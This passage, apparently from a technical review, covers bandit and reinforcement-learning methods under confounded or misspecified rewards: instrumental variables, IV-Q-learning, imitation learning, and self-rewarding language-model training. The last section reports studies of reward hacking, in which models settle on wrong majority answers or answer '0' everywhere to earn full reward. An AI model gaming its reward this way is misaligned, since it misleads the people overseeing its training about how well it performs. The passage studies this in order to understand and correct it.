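The algorithm drops clearly inferior arms and picks at random among the others, using probabilities that yield more information when more reward is at stake. Its regret with d features grows roughly as d√T, about as slowly as in an ordinary linear bandit. Randomness is essential because, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved, any learner whose choice is fully determined by its past data loses at least T/2 in some two-armed problem. Most standard linear bandit algorithms, including UCB types, choose in this way. *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits* (2025) achieved regret that grows only logarithmically when there is a gap between the best arm and the rest.

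The difference between arms doesn't have to be linear either. Carranza, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2022), in *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles*, estimate it with any machine-learning model, by minimising the average of

(R − m(v) − (I − p) × τ(v))²

where I is 1 for the second arm, p is the known probability of choosing that arm, m(v) is a rough guess at the average reward and τ(v) is the estimated difference. A bad guess for m makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. They proved that a model of the differences is never further from the truth, in their measure, than the same type of model applied to the rewards themselves. Their algorithm also outperformed reward-based methods in experiments where the difference between arms was simpler than the rewards.

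### Wrong models without confounding

If the trap comes from fitting a line to a curve, it should also occur when nothing is confounded and every reward is accurate apart from noise. Guo and Xu (2026) give such a case in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*. The context x is −4 or 1 with equal probability. Arm A's average reward is 1/2 and arm B's is 1/12, whatever the context. But the learner assumes that an arm's reward is θx, a line through the origin.

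Suppose the learner mostly picks A when x = 1 and B when x = −4. A's rewards are positive where x is positive, so A gets a positive slope, about 0.41. B's rewards are positive where x is negative, so B gets a slightly negative slope, about −0.02. These slopes favour the choices the learner was already making. If it starts with the opposite choices, the signs reverse and the data again support those choices. Either way, it picks the worse arm half the time and loses about 0.21 per round. In 2,500 simulated runs of LinUCB, a standard algorithm that here tried each arm at least 1% of the time, the estimates clustered around two values.

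Guo and Xu show that inverse propensity weighting makes each arm's estimate converge to the line through the origin that fits best across all contexts. This removes the dependence on early luck, but the model is still wrong. The best slopes are −0.09 for A and −0.01 for B, so a learner using them would choose A at x = −4 and B at x = 1. Adding an intercept would solve the problem completely. Guo and Xu also found that policies tend to settle more reliably if their probabilities change smoothly with the estimates instead of jumping to whichever arm is slightly ahead.

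Most guarantees for contextual bandits assume realizability, which means that some function in the learner's model class gives the true average rewards. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, study what happens when the best function is off by up to w. For linear models with d features, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows roughly as

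d√T + w√d × T

The second term comes from the model being wrong, and its size per round doesn't shrink with more data. Foster and colleagues' algorithm matches this rate without being given w in advance. *Taming the Monster* and similar work make no assumptions about the model, but their guarantees only compare the learner with the best policy on a given list, and that policy may be poor.

These are worst cases. According to *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), a wrong model does no lasting harm if its error is small compared with the gap between the best and second-best arms divided by √d. If the error is larger, regret on some problems grows in proportion to time.

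A badly wrong model can also be harmless. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2023) describe a learner choosing between two arms worth 20 and 18, which it assumes are worth 3θ and θ. Data from the first arm alone give a θ of 6.7, and data from the second alone give 18. Any mixture gives a value in between, so θ is positive and the learner always prefers the first arm, which is the right choice. Its model is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap between the arms. If the arms were worth 18 and 20, however, the learner would always pick the wrong one. Banerjee and Gopalan proved that ε-greedy and LinUCB have regret of order √T whenever every possible mixture of data leads to the right choice, as in the first case. In Li and colleagues' example, by contrast, the loss is either 1.41 or 0.008, depending on the mixture of data.

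### When an instrument is still needed

The comparison between arms works because the common error cancels. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) notes that neither the best action nor the regret depends on a term that all arms share. *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the shared term is fixed before the learner draws an arm. Free time might raise clicks on every article equally, but it could also matter more for long sports reports than for short news items, in which case its effect would not be a shared term.

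An error that differs between arms may still be part of the reward the learner is meant to maximize. Extra clicks from readers with free time are real clicks. If older readers have more free time and spend it on sports reports, the site should show them sports reports. To do so, it needs only the average reward of each article at each age, which random choice provides. An instrument would remove the contribution of free time from the estimates and could lead to a worse policy. An instrument would be useful if the link between age and free time were expected to change, or if the goal were to estimate the effect of age itself.

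The case is different if the error exists only in the records. Suppose one article asks for a rating in a way that older readers find hard to refuse, which inflates their recorded ratings. Comparing the articles at each age would still include this inflation in the difference, however much the site explores. A valid instrument for age could recover how the article's true value varies with age. But if the article's ratings were also 0.3 too high for everyone, the instrument could not reveal this, because the extra 0.3 would be the same at every value of the instrument.

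IV-Greedy doesn't handle errors that differ between arms either. Its proof assumes that each round's error is the same whichever arm the learner picks, and in that case comparing the arms would be enough to find the best policy. In the example with promotions and sentiment, suppose the safe arm's records contained no error. Sentiment's contribution to the records would then average 0.5 in rounds without a promotion and 0 in rounds with one, and joint 2SLS would give α − 0.5. Separate 2SLS on randomly assigned rounds, as in phase 1, would still give α. So a learner whose arms have different recording errors needs both an instrument and ordinary exploration, and it has to analyze the random rounds separately from those in which it chose the arm.

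An instrument can also be necessary when one of the arms produces no record for comparison, as when a lender refuses a loan. If the lender's repayment records contain an error that varies with the applicant's income, the lender can learn the average recorded repayment at each income by lending at random, but not how much of that average is error.

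## Reinforcement learning with instruments and its tests (2021 to 2026)

IV-Greedy assumes that each round is independent of the last, so it doesn't suit a platform whose bonuses affect next month's number of users. In the paper that introduced reinforcement bias, Li and colleagues added instruments to Q-learning and Actor-Critic, two standard algorithms for Markov decision processes. They proved that under certain conditions both modified algorithms learn the best policy for the latent reward. However, the rider example doesn't meet those conditions, and neither of the paper's two tests shows an instrument removing reinforcement bias.

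### IV-Q-learning

When there are too many states and actions to list in a table, Q-learning can approximate the value of an action by a weighted sum of features:

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a)

For the platform, the features φ could be 1, s, a, sa, s² and a², where s is the number of users and a is the bonus. The learner has to find the six coefficients in θ. After each period it compares its estimate with what happened:

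D = R + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

It then adds αDφ(s, a) to the coefficients, where the step size α shrinks over time. If D is positive, the action did better than expected, so the update raises the action's estimated value. The coefficients settle where Dφ averages zero.

An error ε in the observed reward is also part of D, so it adds E[εφ] to the average of Dφ. This extra term is zero if the error averages zero for every state and action. Otherwise it moves the coefficients away from their true values.

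IV-Q-learning makes two updates after each period, using a list of instruments Z:

1. It updates a regression that predicts the features from the instruments. If M is the matrix of regression coefficients, the predicted features are MZ.
2. It changes θ by αD × MZ instead of αDφ.

D stays the same, but the extra term is now M × E[εZ], which is zero if the instruments are uncorrelated with the error.

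In the earlier lottery example, A = Z + U and R = A + U. With γ = 0 and A as the only feature, ordinary Q-learning settles at θ = 1.5, where E[(R − θA)A] = 3 − 2θ = 0. IV-Q-learning settles at the true effect, θ = 1, where E[(R − θA)Z] = 1 − θ = 0. When γ = 0, IV-Q-learning is 2SLS performed one observation at a time.

### Conditions on the instruments

As with IV-Greedy, the instruments must be uncorrelated with the error in the reward, and must be numerous and strong enough to tell all the coefficients apart. (A feature unrelated to the error can serve as its own instrument.)

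Markov decision processes add a condition that Li and colleagues call transition irrelevance. Given the present state and action, the instrument must be independent of the next state, because D includes the next state's value. Suppose press coverage of the bonus lottery attracts 0.1 extra users next month for each unit of bonus the lottery hands out, and each extra user is worth 2 in future reward. At γ = 0.95, the algorithm would overstate the value of a unit of bonus by 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.19. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a similar rule, that the instrument may affect the next state only through the action.

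Li and colleagues state the condition on the reward error as E[εZ | S, A] = 0, which is too strong. In both of their tests, the list Z includes the constant 1, so the condition implies that E[ε | S, A] = 0. The observed reward would then be unbiased, and no instrument would be needed. Their derivation uses only the weaker condition E[εZ] = 0, so the mistake seems to be in the statement and not in the method. *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) assumes that the error averages zero at each value of the instrument, which allows rewards to be biased.

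Li and colleagues' main result is a central limit theorem. After many periods, the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve centred on zero. With suitable step sizes, the width of the curve shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of periods, so four times as much data halves the typical error. The learner can then calculate confidence intervals for its coefficients and for the best action in each state. These intervals must be wider when successive periods resemble each other. If the correlation between updates is 0.5 one period apart and halves with each further period, the intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as for independent data.

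The theorem assumes that the equations have only one solution within a range chosen in advance. It therefore does not cover a learner with several fixed points, like the news website.

The convergence guarantee for IV-Q-learning also requires that the discount factor γ not be too close to 1, unless the behaviour policy is close to the best one and the instruments are strong. Whatever the behaviour policy, the formal condition implies that the instruments explain more than a fraction γ² of the variation in the action that the state leaves unexplained, which is 72% at γ = 0.85 and 90% at γ = 0.95. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm can still work when it does not hold.

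### IV-Actor-Critic

Li and colleagues analyse IV-Q-learning under a fixed behaviour policy, so its estimates never affect the data it learns from. Biased rewards would therefore cause ordinary endogeneity bias instead of reinforcement bias. The 2026 thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* lists their work among methods for learning from a confounded offline dataset.

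IV-Actor-Critic does have the loop, because it acts on a policy that it keeps improving. Its critic estimates the value of each action under the current policy and works like IV-Q-learning, except that D contains the value of the action the learner takes next instead of the maximum.

The other part, the actor, adjusts the policy. Suppose the policy draws bonuses from a normal distribution with mean m(s) and standard deviation σ. After each period, the actor changes the mean in proportion to

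Q(s, a) × (a − m(s)) / σ²

If bonuses above the mean have higher estimated values than those below it, these changes raise the mean on average. In the simulations, the critic's step sizes are ten times the actor's, so that its value estimates can track the changing policy.

The theorem for this algorithm does not need the condition on γ. Instead, it requires that from any policy in the permitted range, the actor's average step leads towards the best policy. The theorem therefore doesn't cover problems where the actor could get stuck at an inferior local optimum.

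### An error that follows the action

In Li and colleagues' rider model, the latent reward is θSA − A²/2, where S is the number of users, A is the bonus and θ is the bonus's true effectiveness. The average inflation is βA². Suppose bonuses don't affect future users. If the manager's current estimate of θ is θ̂, she sets the bonus at A = θ̂S, which would be best if the estimate were right. Inflation then averages βθ̂SA, so once she adds back the cost A²/2, which she knows, her new estimate is θ + βθ̂. Over many rounds it settles at θ/(1 − β), which is about 0.36 if θ = 0.25 and β = 0.3.

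Suppose she now adds a small lottery amount to each bonus and uses it as an instrument. Her policy is now A = θ̂S plus the lottery amount. A small increase in the bonus raises inflation by 2βA, or about 2βθ̂S, so after adding back the known cost A²/2 she gets a new estimate of

θ + 2βθ̂

When she acts on this and repeats the process, her estimate settles at θ/(1 − 2β) = 0.625. The instrument more than triples the bias. Her policy earned 82% of the highest possible latent reward without the instrument, but with it she does worse than if she paid no bonus.

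As in the earlier example of inflated ratings, the instrument's estimate includes the inflation. The policy A = 0.625S maximises the score. A learner with a² among its features would arrive at the same policy with or without an instrument, because the average score is then an exact function of the features.

A valid instrument would have to change A without changing the average of A². This is possible in special cases, such as when bonuses are spread evenly around zero, but not when every bonus is positive. So the method doesn't solve the problem that Li and colleagues use to introduce it. It suits errors that come from something else that varies with the action, such as the holiday weeks in the lottery example.

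### The simulations

The error in the simulations has a different source. Each bonus is the sum of two random parts, A = A₁ + A₂. A₁ varies around the average that the policy sets for the current state, and A₂ is an independent adjustment that averages zero. The latent reward is SA − A², and the error averages 0.8A₂². The learner observes A₁ and uses it as the instrument, which is valid because the error depends only on A₂. However, the simulation no longer describes riders, who would respond to the whole bonus.

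The learners start with an average bonus of either 0.6S, which is close to the best policy (the easy case), or 0.8S (the hard case). Each run lasts 10,000 periods. The table gives the average bonus that each algorithm recommends when S = 1, and how often its 95% confidence intervals contain the best bonus in three states.

| Case | Best bonus | Uncorrected Q-learning (calculated) | IV-Q-learning | IV-Actor-Critic | Coverage, IV-Q-learning | Coverage, IV-Actor-Critic |
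| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.85, easy | 0.575 | 0.569 | 0.574 | 0.572 | 98–99% | 91–97% |
| γ = 0.85, hard | 0.575 | 0.524 | 0.579 | 0.576 | 94–97% | 93–97% |
| γ = 0.95, easy | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.608 | 0.599 | 93–94% | 96–97% |
| γ = 0.95, hard | 0.593 | 0.546 | 0.643 | 0.611 | 65–74% | 95–97% |

Li and colleagues did not include an uncorrected learner, but their settings determine the policy one would reach if it converged. Someone who sees only the total bonus would find an average error of 0.032 + 0.2(A − m)², where m is the behaviour policy's average bonus for that state. The third column gives the best policy for a reward that includes this error.

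In the easy cases, there was almost no bias to correct at S = 1. In the hard case with γ = 0.85, the instrument removed a bias of about 9%. With γ = 0.95, IV-Q-learning overshot the best bonus by about as much as the uncorrected learner would undershoot it. The instrument explains only half of the variation in bonuses that the state does not, so the convergence condition fails in all four cases. The algorithm still did well in most of them. Li and colleagues helped it converge by rescaling its updates with a matrix estimated beforehand.

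IV-Actor-Critic performed well in every case, but an uncorrected Actor-Critic that converged would also find the best policy in this simulation. The actor compares bonuses above its own average m with bonuses below it, and the error 0.2(A − m)² is the same at equal distances above and below m. The error inflates the score of every policy the actor can choose by the same average of 0.064 per period, so it doesn't change which policy scores highest. Although the simulation has a loop and biased rewards, the policy has no reinforcement bias for the instrument to remove.

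Li and colleagues also tried a method that estimates the reward by 2SLS and then uses inverse propensity weights to evaluate other policies from the original data. It took about a hundred times as long as IV-Q-learning, and its errors were mostly larger. The weights multiply over many periods, so a few sequences of actions can dominate the result. In the hard case with γ = 0.95, though, its typical error at S = 1 was slightly smaller (0.103 against 0.116).

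### Share buybacks

Li and colleagues' empirical study is about companies that buy back their own shares. A buyback divides the company's earnings among fewer shares. Ignoring the cost of the buyback, a company that earned $2.99 per share when analysts had forecast $3.00 could close the gap by retiring 0.33% of its shares. Companies that would narrowly miss a forecast are therefore more likely to buy back shares.

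The study uses 5,666 buybacks by 1,195 companies from 1996 to 2020, and sets up the problem as follows:

- **State:** earnings per share.
- **Action:** the amount bought, as a share of the company's market value.
- **Latent reward:** the value the company creates in the period, including innovation and reputation.
- **Observed reward:** the abnormal return on the shares over the five days around an earnings announcement, calculated using matched companies.
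- **Instrument:** whether earnings per share would have fallen slightly short of the forecast without the buyback.

The learned policy is to buy back 3–4% of market value, almost regardless of earnings. The average recommendation is 3.4%, while companies bought 1.5% on average (the medians are 3.3% and 0.9%). Li and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reinforcement bias.

The study doesn't establish that it is one. It doesn't test whether companies changed their buybacks in response to earlier returns, or estimate what they believed about the benefits. A company might buy less than 3.4% because it is short of cash, or because its managers want to spend the money elsewhere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that taxes and managers' private interests may influence buybacks. They also don't report results for an uncorrected Q-learner trained on the same records, so we can't tell how much the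 instrument changed the recommendation.

Reinforcement bias could explain the direction of the gap. If companies buy back shares when investors are gloomy, and that gloom also depresses returns, buybacks will look less valuable than they are. But companies with more past buybacks were closer to the recommended amount, and one might expect the opposite if learning from biased returns made errors grow. In any case, experience, age, size and valuation together explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of the gap.

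The 3.4% is uncertain. It depends on the coefficient on a², which measures how fast the benefit of further buybacks falls. The yes-or-no instrument gives only one comparison at each level of earnings, and one comparison can't separate the effects of a and a². To separate them, the algorithm has to use differences in the instrument's effect between companies with high and low earnings, and assume that its quadratic formula holds for all of them.

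Li and colleagues report an F statistic of 12.19, above the usual threshold of 10. It comes from a simpler regression in which the buyback is the only endogenous variable, so it doesn't show that the instruments can separate the effects of a, sa and a². By the ordinary formula, an F of 12 with 5,666 cases means that the instruments explain less than 1% of the variation in buybacks, while the convergence condition would require more than 90%. However, Li and colleagues checked convergence by solving the equations directly and got nearly the same policy.

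They defend the instrument by arguing that narrowly missing a forecast is luck. That is plausible if the margin is narrow enough, but luck alone doesn't guarantee exclusion. The observed reward is the market's reaction to an earnings announcement, and investors may react differently if they can see that a company met its forecast only by buying shares. A company facing a near miss might also cut other spending, which could affect both the return and next year's earnings. And if investors routinely overreact to large buybacks, the error depends on the action, as in the rider example.

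### Weak and lagged instruments

Li and colleagues suggest that a company with no lottery or near miss to use can take earlier states and actions as instruments. These are correlated with the present state, and they satisfy transition irrelevance if the shocks to the state are independent over time. Older states and actions are weaker instruments. If the correlation between states halves each period, last period's state explains 25% of the variation in the present one, and the state three periods ago explains less than 2%. Using many lags together can help, but many weak instruments can also bias the estimates.

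An older instrument isn't necessarily more valid, because the error in the reward may also persist. Suppose the recorded state is S = X + U and the observed reward is S + U, where X and U are independent and have equal variance. The true effect of S is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.5. Suppose also that X keeps, on average, half of its value from one period to the next. The table shows the estimate when the instrument is an earlier value of S.

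| Share of U that persists each period | One period earlier | Two periods earlier | Three periods earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.29 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.80 |

Using an older instrument helps only if the error fades faster than the rest of the state. If customers' moods last longer than changes in the number of users, an older instrument will give the platform a worse estimate.

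### Copying an expert

Past states work better if the disturbance lasts for a known, short time. Researchers have used them this way in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions instead of maximising a reward. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone flying a quadcopter drone in a persistent wind.

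Say the pilot tries to follow a straight line, and each second steers back by half of the drone's distance s from it. Each gust of wind u lasts two seconds. The recorded movement a and the next position are

a(t) = −0.5s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1)

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)

The gusts are independent, with a variance of 1. A gust that has just pushed the drone right is still pushing it right, so the pilot seems to steer back less than she does. A regression of a on s gives −0.25 instead of −0.5. In the same wind, a learner that copied this rule would have an average squared distance of 8 from the line, compared with the pilot's 4.

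Swamy and colleagues study one round of copying. If the copy's flights then trained another learner, the error would compound. The second copy would steer back by 0.125 of its distance and the third by 0.0625. In this example, each generation would halve the correction and double the squared distance.

The instrument is the drone's previous position. It affects the present position, but neither of the gusts in a(t) had started in time to influence it. The estimate is

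Cov(s(t−1), a(t)) / Cov(s(t−1), s(t)) = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5

which is the pilot's true rule. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, remarks that "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free".

Swamy and colleagues designed two algorithms for more complicated policies. DoubIL first copies the expert in the ordinary way. It then uses this rough copy and a simulator to generate a new present state from each recorded past state. Finally, it fits a policy that predicts the expert's recorded actions from the simulated states. This works because the simulated states weren't affected by the particular gusts that affected those actions. ResiduIL needs no simulator and looks for a policy whose errors a second model can't predict from the past state.

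On three simulated control tasks, both algorithms did better than ordinary copying, and on two of them they nearly matched the expert with enough data. The experimenters had added noise that lasted exactly two steps, so they knew which past state was a valid instrument.

If each gust lasts three seconds instead, the drone's previous position is no longer a valid instrument and gives an estimate of −0.34, while the position two seconds earlier gives −0.5. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, found that Swamy and colleagues' algorithms performed much worse when noise lasted one step longer than expected.

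Zeng and colleagues propose a test for finding the right past state. The learner starts with the most recent state and works backward. For each candidate, it estimates a policy and checks whether the policy's errors are independent of that candidate, stopping at the first one that passes. In simulations, the test eventually chose correctly more than 80% of the time. However, they proved that every candidate passes if all relationships are linear and the noise is normally distributed. In the drone example with normal gusts, the test would accept the previous position and the wrong estimate of −0.34.

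*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) allows for both hidden factors that the expert can see but the learner can't and noise that neither can see. Its algorithm uses past trajectories as instruments and outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks.

### Confounded transitions and methods without instruments

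Hidden factors can also bias a learner's estimate of what happens next. *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of deciding which babies should be born in hospitals with high-level intensive care. Mothers with riskier pregnancies are more likely to choose these hospitals, which makes the hospitals look less effective than they are. The instrument is the extra travel time to such a hospital.

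In their model, the next state is F(s, a) + e, where the hidden factor e also influences the recorded action. If e averages zero at every value of the instrument z, then

E[s′ | z] = E[F(s, a) | z]

The learner uses this equation to estimate F, then calculates the best policy. The data the proof requires grows with the fourth power of the instrument's weakness, so halving the instrument's strength requires 16 times as much data. Liao and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, whereas Li and colleagues address an error in the reward. The hidden factor here actually affects the baby's health, so the learner, unlike the bonus manager, can check its predictions against later outcomes.

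*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses an instrument to adjust the Bellman equation. It assumes that once we know the present state, earlier events tell us nothing more about the hidden factors. An unrecorded illness that influences treatment over several visits would violate this assumption. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses past and present observations as two indirect measurements of a hidden state, so it needs no instrument. The observations must be informative enough to distinguish the possible hidden states.

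Other recent methods deal with decisions that affect outcomes but assume the learner records those outcomes accurately. In *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making*, Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025) train demand models to predict the results of pricing decisions, then choose the decision with the best worst-case result across all the models that fit the data.

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, study health apps whose recommendations can tire patients out or help them form habits. Whether a patient follows today's advice affects her willingness to follow tomorrow's. The researchers estimate these effects by ordinary regression, with some recommendations chosen at random. They also tested a separate planning algorithm on synthetic patients, and in the worst cases it had two to three times less regret than the next best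 method.

Random recommendations are enough here because the model assumes that the app observes each patient's engagement without error. In practice, patients report their own engagement, and randomising would not help if demanding recommendations led them to exaggerate it.

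## Language models rewarded by their own judgments (2023 to 2026)

In most of the earlier examples, people such as customers or police officers supplied the scores. A language model can score its own answers, which saves the cost of human labels. But a mistake in its judgment then affects both its answers and the rewards it gets for them.

### When the majority answer counts as correct

Developers often train language models on mathematical problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program sets each solution's reward by comparing its final answer with the correct one. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The policy is the model, which gives every possible solution a probability.

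This method needs a correct answer to every training problem. By 2023, according to Wilson, Huang and Huang in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers were also fine-tuning models on the answers the models gave most consistently. Self-rewarding reinforcement learning takes this idea further. In the version that *Co-RL* (2026) describes, the model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. Wilson and colleagues report that rewarding answers this way raised the accuracy of one model's majority answers on a standard mathematics test from 66% to 85%.

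*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures of what can go wrong. Here the latent reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the observed reward is the one used in training.

- Reward noise is the average size of the difference between the observed reward and the latent reward.
- Policy-reward coupling is 1 minus the average difference between the observed reward and the reward the model would have given from its own answers alone. It equals 1 when the model is its only judge.
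- Skew is the ratio of total under-reward to total over-reward, minus the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The two ratios would be equal if errors were unrelated to correctness. A negative skew means too much over-reward.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers give the same wrong result, 30% are right and 10% give another wrong result. The table compares majority reward with frequency reward, in which each answer's reward equals the share of answers that give the same result.

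| Answer | Share | Latent reward | Majority reward | Frequency reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common wrong answer | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Right answer | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other wrong answer | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Average error** | | | **0.9** | **0.58** |

Majority reward is off by 1 for 90% of the answers, so its average error is 0.9. The average error of frequency reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58. Majority reward would have been better if the 60% had been right, with no error compared with an average of 0.34 for frequency reward.

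Even with the smaller error, training makes the common wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely, because the wrong answer's reward (0.6) is above the average of 0.46 and the right answer's reward (0.3) is below it. In the next round, the wrong answer earns a higher reward because it is more common. The algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes much of the advantage of frequency reward. After this division, the right answer gets a push of −0.9 instead of −1.2.

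The coupling is 1 for both rewards. Even though over-reward is twice as large as under-reward, the skew for majority reward is slightly positive (0.3/0.6 − 0.3/0.7 = 0.07) because wrong answers are so common here. The skew turns negative if we add a second question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time. Majority reward makes no errors on that question, but 60% of all answers are now right, so the skew is 0.5 − 0.6/0.4 = −1.

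### Which errors do the most damage

To separate the three factors, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on synthetic arithmetic problems. They added errors to correct rewards, controlling their number, their direction and how closely they followed the model's own predictions.

More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. For the same amount of noise, over-reward did more damage than under-reward. Stronger coupling amplified both right and wrong updates, so it helped when the model's majority answer was right and did harm when that answer was wrong.

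In another experiment, Tan and colleagues used ordinary majority reward but corrected some of its errors with the true answers.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Majority voting helps explain the difference between the last two rows. When the majority is wrong, correcting the over-rewards leaves every answer with a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from that question. Correcting the under-rewards in that case gives the right answer a reward of 1, but the common wrong answer also keeps its reward of 1, so training encourages both.

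### Combining several models

Tan and colleagues' remedy trains two or more copies of a model on different questions. The copies pool their answers to each question, and the reward is a mixture of majority reward and frequency reward. If the copies agree confidently, the mixture is closer to majority reward. If they disagree, it is closer to frequency reward, and training uses fewer of the majority's answers. At the end, the method merges the copies into one model.

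On six mathematics tests, the original model averaged 25.7%. The best earlier self-rewarding method raised this to 35.3%, the ensemble to 37.5%, and training on correct answers to 38.9%. The ensemble therefore improved on the best earlier method by 6.2% and remained 3.6% below training on correct answers. (In percentage points, these differences are 2.2 and 1.4.)

The remaining gap was much larger on the synthetic arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen before. The best earlier method reached 60% on them, the ensemble 72% and training on correct answers 93%. Self-rewarding made the model more consistent, but the model also lost some right answers that it used to find occasionally, which average accuracy does not show. Before training, it solved 89% of the arithmetic problems at least once in 16 attempts. This fell to 60% with majority reward and 76% with the ensemble, but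 rose to 96% with correct answers.

### Why wrong majorities may cancel out or spread

A wrong majority does not always reinforce itself, which helps explain why self-rewarding works as well as it does. Wilson and colleagues point out that training updates the same parameters for all questions at once. They calculated that in a typical batch, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority, but the combined update made right answers more likely for 82% of them.

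Wrong rewards can cancel out in this way if they don't all push the model in the same direction. If each reward has a probability p of being flipped at random, the expected update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random therefore shrinks the expected update to 60% of its size but leaves its direction unchanged. When Wilson and colleagues instead chose which 20% to flip based on the length of the answers, the update had little in common with the correct one. When they flipped about 30% this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

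They found that the errors of majority reward were nearly as unrelated to one another as random errors. Even so, after 20 training steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answers on 500 test problems had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority reward, compared with 84.5% with true answers. The accuracy of its single answers rose by similar amounts, 24 percentage points with majority reward and 26 with true answers, so majority reward mostly made single answers match the majority more often.

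*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that early success can give way to collapse as training continues. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that answered "0" to questions about dissolving sugar and the speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning contained the right answers, but it earned the full reward because all its final answers were "0".

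Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why a model might end up giving every question the same answer. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives its preferred one with probability p. If the model samples three answers each time, the average push towards the preferred answer is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero at p = 50%, peaks at 0.096 when p = 79%, and then falls. Below 79%, nudging all the questions towards the same answer produces a further push in that direction, even if half of them started out preferring the other answer.

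The nudge can come from a parameter that affects every question, such as a general tendency to answer "0". That parameter receives the training signal from all N questions, while parameters specific to one question receive only a share of 1/N. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, and the common tendency has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, the model collapsed when

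λ²N × ln(0.096/F₀) > 2.6

where λ is the strength of the common parameter's effect and F₀ is the initial push. At λ = 0.2, a model that starts with p = 60% collapses if it trains on more than about 93 questions, and one that starts with p = 70% if it trains on more than about 480. A model that starts above 79% never collapses in this theory.

Ding cites an earlier finding that real language models were stable with up to 128 training problems but consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. In Ding's own tests on a small neural network, removing the common tendency prevented collapse. The theory could rank training runs by risk but was poor at predicting which ones would collapse. Wilson and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show this kind of drift, though errors in those runs did add up slightly faster than random errors would.

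### Training that looks stable but is wrong

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained models on a simulated robot, image labels and mathematics questions. They injected the biases themselves, so the results show what such biases can do but not how often they arise.

The robot was a single leg learning to hop forward. After a million steps of normal training, the experimenters subtracted 1 from every reward. The robot's true performance then fell by 30–42%, although its policy kept updating with no sign of a breakdown. The error mattered because the task ends when the robot falls, and subtracting 1 cancels the point it normally earns for each step it stays upright. A constant error would not matter in a task that never ends.

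In a second test, the experimenters randomly reversed the direction of the robot's updates. With a 30% chance of reversal, the effects were weak or inconsistent, but with a 70% chance, the robot lost 98% of its performance after another million steps. This fits Wilson and colleagues' formula, under which the average update is 0.4 times the correct one at 30% and −0.4 times at 70%. The negative value means that the robot learns, on average, to do the opposite of what it should. The reversals don't depend on what the robot has already learned, so this test provides little evidence about errors that compound.

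The image test comes closer to a feedback loop. The experimenters trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object, then altered half of the labels on pictures of cars. In one condition, they changed the labels at random. In the other, they changed each label to the network's second choice if it had recognised the car, and to its incorrect answer if it had not.

| Rounds of training with altered labels | Accuracy on cars, random changes | Accuracy on cars, changes based on predictions |
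| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 92% | 50% |
| 20 | 93% | 24% |
| 30 | 94% | 40% |
| 50 | 93% | 23% |

Labels based on the network's predictions did far more damage than random labels, perhaps partly because they concentrated the errors on whatever the network rated most similar to a car. Accuracy did not fall steadily with longer exposure, and it varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points.

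Another loop did little harm. After every round, the experimenters replaced the labels of the 7.5% of images with the lowest-confidence predictions with the network's predictions. After 50 rounds, this had affected about 70% of the images, but the network still recognised 92% of cars.

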